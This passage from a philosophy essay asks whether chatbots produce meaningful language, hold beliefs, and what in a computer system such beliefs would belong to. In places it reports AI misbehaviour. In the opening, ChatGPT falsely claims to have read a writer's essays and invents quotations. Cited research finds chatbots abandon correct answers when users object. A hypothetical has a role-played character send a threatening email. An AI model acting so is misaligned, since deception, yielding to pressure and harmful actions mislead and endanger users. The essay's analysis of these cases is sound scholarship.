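Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a conversation in which we can check the chatbot's claims. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of an exchange in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it links, and it produced lavish praise. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, its answer was that it had read every word, and it attributed lines to her that she said she hadn't written. Its later replies included an admission that it had never seen the text of one essay, but still implied that it had read others, which was also false.

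A scorekeeper can easily list ChatGPT's commitments. Its outputs included claims, answers to challenges and withdrawals, and Stone and Stojnić point out that these fitted together much as remarks in a human conversation do. In this respect ChatGPT is unlike the parrot. But the scorekeeper would have almost no entitlements to record, and a sensible one would stop accepting ChatGPT's claims by default after the first invented quotation.

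We can keep a score for ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT has undertaken any commitments. If Ana keeps making things up, people stop trusting her, and she has reason to care. It isn't obvious whether the model, the company or something else would be responsible for a chatbot's claims in the way Ana is responsible for hers.

Training on human ratings shapes chatbots too, but not always in the way parents and friends shape people. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 research that found chatbots frequently back away from correct answers when users challenge them. Ana should withdraw a claim when Leila gives her a good reason to, so a model that withdraws one merely because the user objects plays Brandom's game badly.

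### Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

A score would make no sense if ChatGPT's outputs were meaningless. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) starts with the idea that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without having beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it has the right causal connection to words somebody wrote.

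Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think that these can borrow their meaning too. They imagine a simple program that swaps the names in human sentences for other names. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved both the words and the structure that connects them. A program that picked words at random might produce the same sentence by luck, but then the sentence would mean nothing, like writing made by the wind in sand. Language models are more like the first program, because they reliably produce text that people can understand and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

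New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, had a part in the Reign of Terror and was executed soon afterwards. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a test in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names the parts of the picture, so that the things it names are new as well.

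On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name has to intend it to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could do this job for the model, and find a problem with each suggestion:

- The people who rated its answers in training might supply the intention. But models without this training can probably do the task too.
- Its designers might supply it. But one team could build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first produced meaningful names.
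- The user might supply it. But a program that generated prompts at random could happen to produce the same request.
- Readers might supply it, which they find the most promising idea. But suppose a frog evolved to croak only before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain". Readers could learn about the weather from it, but it wouldn't be speaking English.

If models had intentions of their own, those intentions would explain how the new names they produce can refer. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count such names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationists give these words. They admit that we could instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, so the evidence is only as strong as our confidence that it does.

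Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that even the old words in a chatbot's output have a literal meaning. In their main example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would judge her statement false, so what "bat" means here must depend on her intention. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the equipment, led her to say the word.

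They argue that a language model has nothing similar, because it turns "bat" into the same list of numbers whatever the word means. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights. They conclude that we only pretend that a chatbot's sentences mean something, as we might if an ant's trail happened to spell Sita's sentence. The pretence is useful because we can still learn from a chatbot that bats are flying mammals.

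The claim about the list of numbers is true only of the first step, because in later layers the numbers also depend on the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the numbers for "racket" in one direction near words like "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". They cite studies of an earlier language model, BERT, as evidence that models separate the senses of a word.

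The argument from the imaginary community is better, but it seems to prove only that the weights alone don't determine meaning. Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth are also the same inside, and many philosophers conclude that they mean different things by "water", not that they mean nothing.

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires intentions to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first, and anyone who credits chatbots with intentions rejects the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as chatbots. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The answer is false and loses the point, though the contestant never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a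 doctor sends a nurse a reminder, meant for the doctor's child, about a test at 4pm. If the nurse then tests a patient at 4pm, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a word has its ordinary meaning because the speaker's language system selected it and because it has a certain history among earlier speakers. Neither condition is about the speaker's intentions, and they argue that language models generally meet both. They also think rules of language determine what a pronoun refers to. In an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, someone says, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, and Stone and Stojnić think we still hear it that way even if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher.

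Stone and Stojnić answer the argument from new names with a human version of the game. A friend sets out to describe the life of the revolutionary Paul Barras under the name "Marion Starlight", but muddles the facts and gives Robespierre's life instead. They say that the text is nonetheless about Robespierre.

These examples show that our words can mean something we didn't intend. But the contestant was still trying to speak English, the doctor was trying to send a message, and the friend was trying to introduce a name, so language may still need intentions in the background. The account of how speakers select words is a better reason to think that a chatbot's "Madrid" refers to Madrid, but it helps less with "Marion Starlight", a name with no earlier history.

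Stone and Stojnić think that meaning requires little, and that a chatbot's sentences can have it even if the chatbot doesn't believe or intend anything. If they are right, Davidson's problem changes when we interpret a chatbot, because we can look up what its sentences mean but still don't know whether it holds any of them true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers at different times. If a chatbot produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain" today and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" tomorrow, both sentences are meaningful, but it isn't clear that the chatbot holds either of them true.

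## Deciding whether the right behaviour is enough

A more consistent chatbot would always say that Madrid is the capital of Spain. It would also recommend Madrid to someone who wanted to visit the Spanish capital, and correct a user who thought the capital was Barcelona. Suppose one interpretation made sense of everything this chatbot did, and we had good reasons to reject strange alternative interpretations. We could still ask whether the chatbot believes that Madrid is the capital or only behaves as if it did.

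Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, divides theories of belief into shallow and deep. On shallow theories, such as Dennett's, to believe something is to respond in the right ways across a wide range of situations, whatever produces the responses. On deep theories, such as Fodor's, the responses must also come from inner states that represent the relevant content.

### Thermostats, chess computers and real patterns

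John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat has beliefs. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and its goal is for the room to be all right. When it believes the room is too cold, it turns on the heating.

McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought the thermostat's beliefs were legitimate but unnecessary, because we understand thermostats well enough without them. Such ascriptions help most with systems whose workings we know little about.

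The thermostat seems a doubtful case even by McCarthy's own test. If we learn that Ana believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a jumper, complain, or check whether someone has left a window open. We can expect a thermostat with the same belief only to turn on the heating. Dennett used the same example but was more careful about the content of the belief. He thought we shouldn't ascribe beliefs about rooms or temperatures to a device that can't tell them apart from other things, so at most the thermostat believes that something is too something.

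Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its next state using the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what someone designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance when they ask what a player who wanted to win would do, since they can't trace the computer's circuits and knowing that it is designed for chess won't reveal its next move.

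Dennett holds that something really has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively from the intentional stance and couldn't feasibly make the same predictions in another way. The second condition rules out the lectern in his example, which supposedly stays put because it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world, since we already knew that it wouldn't move.

Frankish tried the intentional stance on an early version of ChatGPT. He asked where the novelist Balzac had married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a fan should go to see the town where he married. The answers all fitted the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing that belief. On another trial ChatGPT's answer was Paris, so the pattern was real but not very robust.

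In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such patterns are real and do not exist only in the eye of the interpreter. He used pictures made of dots as an example. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots in black and white stripes, but nine of the dots are the wrong colour. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 yes-or-no answers. We could instead describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate one dot among 900, so the list needs only about 90. Dennett counts the pattern as real because this shorter description works whether or not anyone thinks of it. Descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires are likewise much shorter than descriptions of nerves and muscles, though they also have exceptions, because nobody is perfectly rational.

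Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would miss something real if they didn't notice that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and with the same effect on the market. This is a good answer to the charge that interpreters make beliefs up. But very different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of behaviour, and he still needs to show that the mechanism doesn't matter.

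### Superficialism and representationalism

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends the view that what someone believes depends only on facts near the surface, and not on the machinery underneath. For a behaviourist, the surface is outward behaviour, so even a figure made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it somehow acted and reacted exactly like a person who believed it. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experiences and the conclusions a person is ready to draw as part of the surface. On his view, to believe that the dungarees are hideous is to be disposed, among other things, to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them.

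Schwitzgebel's best argument concerns why we care what people believe. Suppose Trina and Jordan both have all these dispositions, but Jordan's insides work quite differently. We could say Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it. But when choosing birthday presents, we would want a word for what they have in common. We would also use that word for new acquaintances, since we know nothing about their insides. He thinks "believe" is already that word.

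Fodor's representationalism requires more than the right behaviour. As Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Deflating Deflationism*, a believer needs an inner state with the right content and the causal powers that folk psychology gives to belief. Fodor argued from the success of folk psychology, which he saw no reason to suppose was "obtained by cheating" (quoted in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*). If we can predict Ana well by saying that she expects rain, the simplest explanation is that something in her represents rain and moves her to act.

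One of Dennett's examples challenges this argument. We might predict a chess program's play very well by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early, even though no part of the program represents any such rule. Fodor could reply that other parts represent the pieces and possible moves, and that the habit results from them. This seems right, but it means a good prediction doesn't guarantee an inner state with exactly the content we attributed.

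The two views also lead to different advice about unfamiliar situations. Past behaviour is a guide to what a system will do next only if whatever produced that behaviour keeps working in the same way. A superficialist can say that the belief consists in the dispositions, including those for situations that haven't arisen yet. But we can't observe all those dispositions, and knowing what produces the system's behaviour would help us find out whether it has them.

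### Block's table machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could hold any conversation of a fixed length, say an hour. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation of that length. When the user types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the user replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on. Its replies would be as sensible as anyone's, but it would only be looking them up. Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that its clever answers showed the intelligence of its programmers.

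Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to belief. If we removed Ana's belief that it will rain, she would change her plans for the umbrella, the washing and the picnic. If we changed one line in the table, the machine would give one different answer at one point in one conversation. The machine has no state that works like a belief, combining with other states to affect many different answers.

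If the machine has no beliefs, then every view on which the right dispositions to speak are enough for having beliefs is false. A behaviourist could require bodily action as well, but we could give a robot a similar table that lists movements for every possible series of sensory inputs. The example doesn't refute Putnam's machine functionalism, because two systems can give the same outputs while passing through differently connected states. It doesn't refute analytic functionalism or representationalism either, because both require inner states that the machine lacks.

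| View | When a system whose behaviour fits an interpretation has beliefs | Whether the table machine has beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Always | Yes |
| Dennett's interpretationism | When the interpretation gives predictions we couldn't feasibly get otherwise | Apparently yes, if such a machine could exist |
| Schwitzgebel's superficialism | When it also has fitting conscious experiences | Not fully, if it has no experiences |
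| Analytic functionalism | When states with the right causes and effects produce the behaviour | No |
| Fodor's representationalism | When states that carry the right contents produce the behaviour | No |

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the user makes forty remarks in an hour and has a hundred sensible options each time. The table would have to cover 100^40, or 10^80, conversations, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. So anything that converses well must work in some other way, and good conversation is still evidence of something richer inside. But this reply defends behaviour only as evidence of belief, and a definition of belief should also give the right answer about imaginary cases. A behaviourist can insist that the machine has beliefs, as with the balsa-wood figure, though few people will find this easy to accept.

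Language models aren't machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the training text. If language models lack beliefs, it must be for a different reason.

### From answering to believing

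Cappelen and Dever think we can decide whether language models have beliefs and desires without first choosing a theory of belief. They start by observing that ChatGPT answers our questions. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, they argue, and anything that knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires much as we do.

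They offer each step as evidence, not as a definition, so examples like Block's don't worry them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could have been standing there.

But the step from knowledge to belief is weaker than it looks, since people were much more willing to say that Kate knew the date in her exam than that she believed it. A sceptic can also question whether answering questions correctly shows knowledge, since we explain a pocket calculator's correct answers by its design and don't conclude that it knows any arithmetic. The argument therefore gives us at most a presumption that language models have beliefs, which good reasons against it could defeat.

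Frankish attributes beliefs to language models but almost no desires. Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and he thinks a language model has no needs that informing or comforting us would meet. He attributes to it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player must give replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. In the same way, a chess computer wants only to play chess. Attributing only this desire was sensible for a program that only chatted. But for an agent that compares flights, buys a ticket and tries another website when the payment fails, we make better predictions if we also say that it wants to buy the ticket.

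### Consciousness and borrowed meaning

One reason to deny that language models have beliefs is that they may not be conscious. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine someone who acts as if dungarees are hideous but who, on seeing them, feels delight or only hears a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that this person believes dungarees are hideous. He concludes that something with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of a believer.

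The example shows that the wrong feelings can count against a belief, but it is less clear that having no feelings does. Ana keeps her belief about the rain while she hunts for her keys and feels nothing about the weather. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* adds that psychologists often attribute unconscious attitudes to people, and explain the behaviour of insects without deciding whether insects are conscious. A lack of consciousness would be a much better reason to deny that a chatbot is in pain than to deny that it has beliefs.

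Another reason is that the meaning in a chatbot's words comes from people. John Searle distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts, which are about things in their own right, from the derived intentionality of sentences and maps, which are about things because people use them to represent those things. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that a model's output has only the derived kind, which it gets from the people who wrote the training text.

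Cappelen and Dever reply that much of our own thinking also gets its content from elsewhere. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned some physicists' words, which already had their meaning. Even her visual perception may get its content from evolution, which shaped her eyes and brain to detect certain things. So content that comes from elsewhere can still be the content of a belief. This reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that a language model has any state with content of its own, since a printed page also gets its meaning from elsewhere and has no beliefs.

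### Only predicting the next word

Cappelen and Dever point out that sceptics need an argument for the word "just" when they say, as they often do, that a language model is just autocomplete or just multiplies numbers. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the redescription fallacy. Someone commits it if they infer that a model can only predict text from the fact that developers trained it to do that.

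Grzankowski and colleagues say a sceptic would have to show that the explanation in terms of prediction competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs, and that it is the better of the two. Usually they don't compete, just as we can explain why Ana reaches for her umbrella by her nerve cells as well as by her belief. Being able to reason helps a model predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", so training on prediction might teach it to reason. "It predicts the next word" also fits any output, so it gives us little idea which output to expect.

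They admit that the sceptic has a better case about feelings. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. The same seems true of the words "I believe", so "I believe it will rain" is much weaker evidence of a belief when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from Ana.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives a more careful version of the sceptical view. He says that when we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. He argues that knowing "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, even though those words don't state a fact.

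Shanahan is right that these are different kinds of knowledge, but a system could have both. He also requires that a believer be able to correct its beliefs using evidence from the world. The bare model can't do this, any more than an encyclopedia can, so he thinks only the larger system around it could qualify. In 2022 he was discussing a simple question-answering program. An agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line comes closer to meeting his requirement. But its weights usually stay fixed, so the correction may not outlast the task.

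### What mistakes show

Suppose a student gets top marks on her own tutor's tests but does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. We would suspect that she had memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a similar argument that if a language model can do a task only when the wording is familiar, we should doubt that it has the ability it seemed to have.

They reply that a failure can have other causes. Some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word in chunks rather than as separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Models also had trouble with a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother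 had died. People make similar slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's.

Cappelen and Dever make the same point by imagining aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

These replies work well against the conclusion that language models have no beliefs at all, but they do less to show that a model has any particular belief. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Its answer began with iron and ended with cobalt, the correct element. Even if the model had many beliefs, it may not have had one about this.

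It is also hard to say which mistakes matter. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a system that never feels it may have no beliefs, but the discomfort could also be a quirk of human believers. Grzankowski and colleagues call this difficulty the specificity problem, and it arises for Lewis's platitudes too.

### Loaded words and make-believe

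Some sceptics would rather change how we talk. Shanahan thinks it is harmless to say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, since everyone knows this is shorthand. It is easier to forget this with language models, because simply telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and advice like that normally works only on people. He asks us to keep reminding ourselves how the system works and checking whether we would still want to use a word like "believes".

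DeVita goes further and argues that interpretationism ascribes too much. A robot vacuum cleaner behaves as if it wants to find dust, but DeVita denies that this description is accurate. Psychological words, DeVita argues, normally refer to states of living brains, so applying them to models suggests a likeness to people that may not exist. DeVita proposes neutral terms instead. A system in a "B-state", for example, takes a query, consults its stored information and produces an answer with a degree of certainty. A system in a "D-state" ranks the possible answers by some goal and gives the top one.

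These terms are safer, but they leave out most of what beliefs and desires do. A B-state is only used to answer queries, whereas Ana's belief makes her take an umbrella even when nobody has asked her anything. Functionalists would also deny that "belief" refers only to states of living brains. The complaint is more convincing against interpretationists, who have to explain why a good story about a vacuum cleaner's wishes isn't enough to make it wish for anything. Dennett's proviso helps with the simplest machines, because we can predict them from their design, but it makes whether something has beliefs depend partly on whether we can predict it in other ways.

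Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that we can keep using the ordinary words as part of a game of make-believe. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory doubts this, because if the secretary had thought the program was a person, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. She was more likely playing along, like someone who cries at the death of a character in a play.

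We can still learn from make-believe. Mallory compares a chatbot to a pocket calculator, which doesn't mean anything by the marks on its screen. We treat the marks as an answer, and we learn the sum from them because they reliably match the result of working it out correctly.

This is a plausible account of how many people use chatbots, though not of those who sincerely think their chatbot has a mind. It also leaves open whether chatbots have beliefs. Mallory claims that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but he treats whether the network inside represents anything as a separate question. We can usually predict a fictional character because an author with a mind has imagined what the character would do, and chatbots may have no such author. A fictionalist has to say what takes the author's place, and the answer might involve beliefs.

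### Graded belief and quasi-belief

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* recommends treating belief as a matter of degree. A person, a language model and a thermostat could then differ in how fully they believe things, and along more than one dimension. How fully something believes is different from its credence, which is how confident it is. Ana's credence in rain may be only 0.2, but she fully has that credence. A chatbot's output might express complete certainty even though the system only partly met the conditions for believing anything.

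If we treat belief as a matter of degree, we can report that a model draws the right conclusions from a claim but drops it as soon as a user objects. However, we then have to decide which dimensions of belief matter and how to weigh them. Some questions also need a yes-or-no answer. For example, if a company's chatbot tells a customer something false, whether it lied depends on whether it believed what it said.

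Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models may have a less demanding kind of belief, which they call "F-belief" after Fodor. An F-belief needs only to be an inner state with the right content and causal role, without the self-awareness or emotion that human belief may involve. This standard is clearer than a scale, but good behaviour alone can't show that a model has F-beliefs, because we also have to find the inner state.

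Chalmers proposes that a system has the quasi-belief that it will rain if we can interpret it as believing so, and this interpretation makes sense of what it does and helps predict what it will do next. The system doesn't need any particular internal workings. Ana has this quasi-belief as well as the belief. A chatbot can have the quasi-belief whether or not it believes anything, and so could Block's table machine.

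DeVita complains that explanations by quasi-belief are hollow, which is partly true. These explanations help us predict a system, but they don't distinguish one that works like Ana from one that looks everything up. They also face the problem of rival interpretations. Unless we add rules for choosing between interpretations, Karl has the quasi-beliefs of the bubble reading as well as the ordinary ones.

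Schwitzgebel uses a similar term, "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. In early 2025 he thought models met these conditions for very well-known facts, but not in general.

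He expects the asterisk to disappear. Suppose a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left a patient's pills, finds them gone, and asks who moved them. People will naturally say that it believed the pills were in the drawer, and after enough years of talking like this they may mean it literally. The meaning of "belief" would then have changed, and anyone asking whether the robot was conscious would have to use another word.

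## Deciding what in a computer system the attribution is about

Before we attribute a belief to a chatbot, we have to decide what has the belief, which we can call its bearer. When we say that Ana believes it will rain, we don't have to explain which Ana we mean, because she has one body and one history, and the person who heard the forecast is the person who picks up the umbrella. But a chatbot's weights may be producing text in thousands of conversations at once, on machines in several cities, and under more than one name.

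### One model, two conversations

Suppose Ana and Tom both ask the same chatbot whether closing their high street to cars would help the shops. Ana pastes in a survey from a town where takings rose after a closure, and the chatbot says that closing the street would help. Tom pastes in a report from a town where shops went out of business, and the chatbot says that it would do harm. In each conversation, the chatbot keeps to its answer when asked follow-up questions. It gives Ana a draft letter to the council in favour of the closure, and Tom a plan for a petition against it.

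If Ana and Tom had each asked for a debating speech, we would have no reason to attribute either belief to anything, because the chatbot would be arguing for an assigned side, as a barrister does. But neither asked it to take a side, and in each conversation the conclusion follows from the evidence and guides the later advice, much as a belief would.

| Possible bearer | What believing that the closure would help would involve | Whether it has contradictory beliefs about the high street |
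|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Fixed numbers that favour this answer in any conversation | No, unless we count everything the weights can produce, and then yes |
| A running copy on hardware | A state of certain chips while they work on Ana's conversation | Yes, if the same chips also handle Tom's |
| A single conversation | A state that comes from Ana's survey and shapes the later replies to her | No, because each conversation has one of the beliefs |
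| The character | The assistant's being convinced by the survey | No if each conversation has its own assistant, yes if they share one |
| An agent with tools and stored notes | A conclusion that the agent saves and uses in later tasks | Yes, if it saves and relies on both conclusions |

### The weights and the hardware

Nothing Ana pasted in changed the weights, so they can't have learned anything from her survey. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list Chalmers's reasons for thinking that we aren't talking to the model itself: the model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs fits it.

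We say that a model believes Paris is the capital of France. This seems harmless, because almost any conversation with the model would support the claim. We can treat the remark as a generalisation about the model's conversations.

Hardware does change and act, but machines don't correspond one to one with conversations. A company's software may send Ana's first message to a machine in New York, her second to Texas and her third to California. Each of those machines is also processing other people's messages. If the chips were the bearer of the beliefs and desires, the ones in California would be giving advice based on a survey that chips in New York had read.

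### Chalmers's threads

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who say that a new being, often with its own name, has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he asks what these people are talking to. Beckmann and Butlin list his five requirements for what we talk to. It should really process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, appear to have coherent beliefs and desires, actually have them, and be a single unified system.

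The model does badly on coherence, and the hardware doesn't stay the same throughout the conversation. The next candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the processing happens. But a company may switch models during the conversation, and Chalmers thinks the thing we are talking to can survive the switch.

He therefore proposes that the attribution is about a thread. Congdon (2025) quotes the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A thread is a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before, and an instance succeeds another if the system sends it the conversation so far as context. The Texas machine's work on Ana's second message succeeds the New York machine's work on her first, so both belong to the same thread. No part of Tom's conversation reaches Ana's, so his belongs to another thread,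 and neither thread contradicts itself.

Something spread over many machines can still be real. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* describes Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which keeps our purchases in one place even though no single computer runs it. Chalmers also compares threads to the television series *Severance*, in which an office worker has one set of memories at work and another at home. If we think memory matters more than the body to a person's identity, we will count two people, and by the same reasoning two interlocutors for Ana and Tom. Chalmers claims only that threads have quasi-beliefs, so he needn't show that they have minds.

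Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting interlocutor that a chatbot seems to provide is an illusion. Patients in Britain once saw the same doctor every time, but now often see a different one who has read their notes. Even full transcripts of every appointment wouldn't make the next doctor the same person. Birch argues that a chatbot's replies are likewise connected only by a record of the conversation.

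The analogy leaves out how alike the "doctors" are. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, point out that two running copies of a model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin add that the transcript is not the only link between steps. As a model processes each piece of text, it stores some intermediate results that later steps use. By the 101st piece of text, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 of these links to the earlier pieces.

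These links can carry something like a plan. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. Internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the new line, then steered it towards an ending about a starving rabbit. When another machine takes over with the same model, it usually rebuilds the stored results from the transcript almost identically. A different model would build different results and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that if the conversation had a mind, a change of model gives it a new one, and that Chalmers should have settled on the virtual instance as what the attribution is about.

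For a functionalist, the answer may depend on which attitude we are attributing. Ana's survey and the conclusion drawn from it are in the transcript, so a new model that takes over the conversation will probably keep using them, and the same role will have a new realiser. But the transcript has no record of an unwritten plan to end on "rabbit", so the new model would not receive it.

Software could even switch models after every word, and Congdon expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single words. But a thread that lasts for only one word is far too short to have beliefs of the kind we care about, because a belief comes from evidence, combines with other states and affects what happens later. In Ana's conversation, the survey arrives in one message and affects a letter several messages later, so the bearer of the belief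 has to last at least that long.

### Role-play all the way down

Congdon's other objection is that if a user tells a chatbot to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs will change drastically at once, even though the thread continues. This suggests that the quasi-beliefs belong to the character.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain that chatbot developers put a hidden passage before the conversation that introduces a helpful assistant. The model then produces a plausible continuation of the text, and the most plausible one is what such an assistant would say. They call the model together with the software that picks the words a simulator, and they call the characters it can produce simulacra. On their account, a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has no beliefs and no hidden aims that it pursues through the characters.

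Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot playing a character differs from an ordinary actor. Ana asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it questions, and gives up, and the chatbot tells her the object was a teapot. She then has the software generate that reply again, and this time the object is a watering can, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. Someone who had really thought of a teapot would say "teapot" every time. They conclude that the chatbot never settled on an object, and that it never settles on one exact character either. It keeps a range of characters open, which the conversation narrows.

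This is a good reason not to say that the chatbot believed the object was a teapot, but a weaker reason to doubt the belief about the high street. Ana's survey is in the transcript, and most new versions of the reply would probably reach the same conclusion. Shanahan and colleagues also mention that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, and the rabbit experiment suggests that models sometimes settle on a word without writing anything down.

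The comparison with acting has another weakness. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't poison anyone, because the actor's own beliefs and desires prevent it. On this account, a chatbot has no beliefs or desires of its own behind the character. If it can send emails, a character who wants to send a threatening one may really do so. Shanahan and colleagues admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one then begins to look "a little moot".

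They were also mainly describing models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and the characters now look less fleeting. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three, the most important dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. Some of this structure forms very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits within the first 0.22% of one model's initial training that could still be used to steer the finished model.

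If we can recognise the same character in many conversations, we could say that one assistant is present in all of them, a view Beckmann and Butlin take seriously. It implies that the assistant believes both that closing the high street would help and that it would do harm. They reply that the assistant has separate branches with different experiences, and that this needn't be stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person's earlier beliefs can affect her later ones, whereas nothing in Ana's conversation can combine with anything in Tom's. The shared assistant may have lasting values, but it is a poor candidate for holding beliefs that come from one user's evidence.

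We could instead count a new believer whenever the character changes within a conversation. The villain would then come into existence already remembering everything Ana had told the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. We usually think he remained the same man, although people said he was "no longer Gage". They find the comparison inconclusive because a chatbot has no body to make it one individual.

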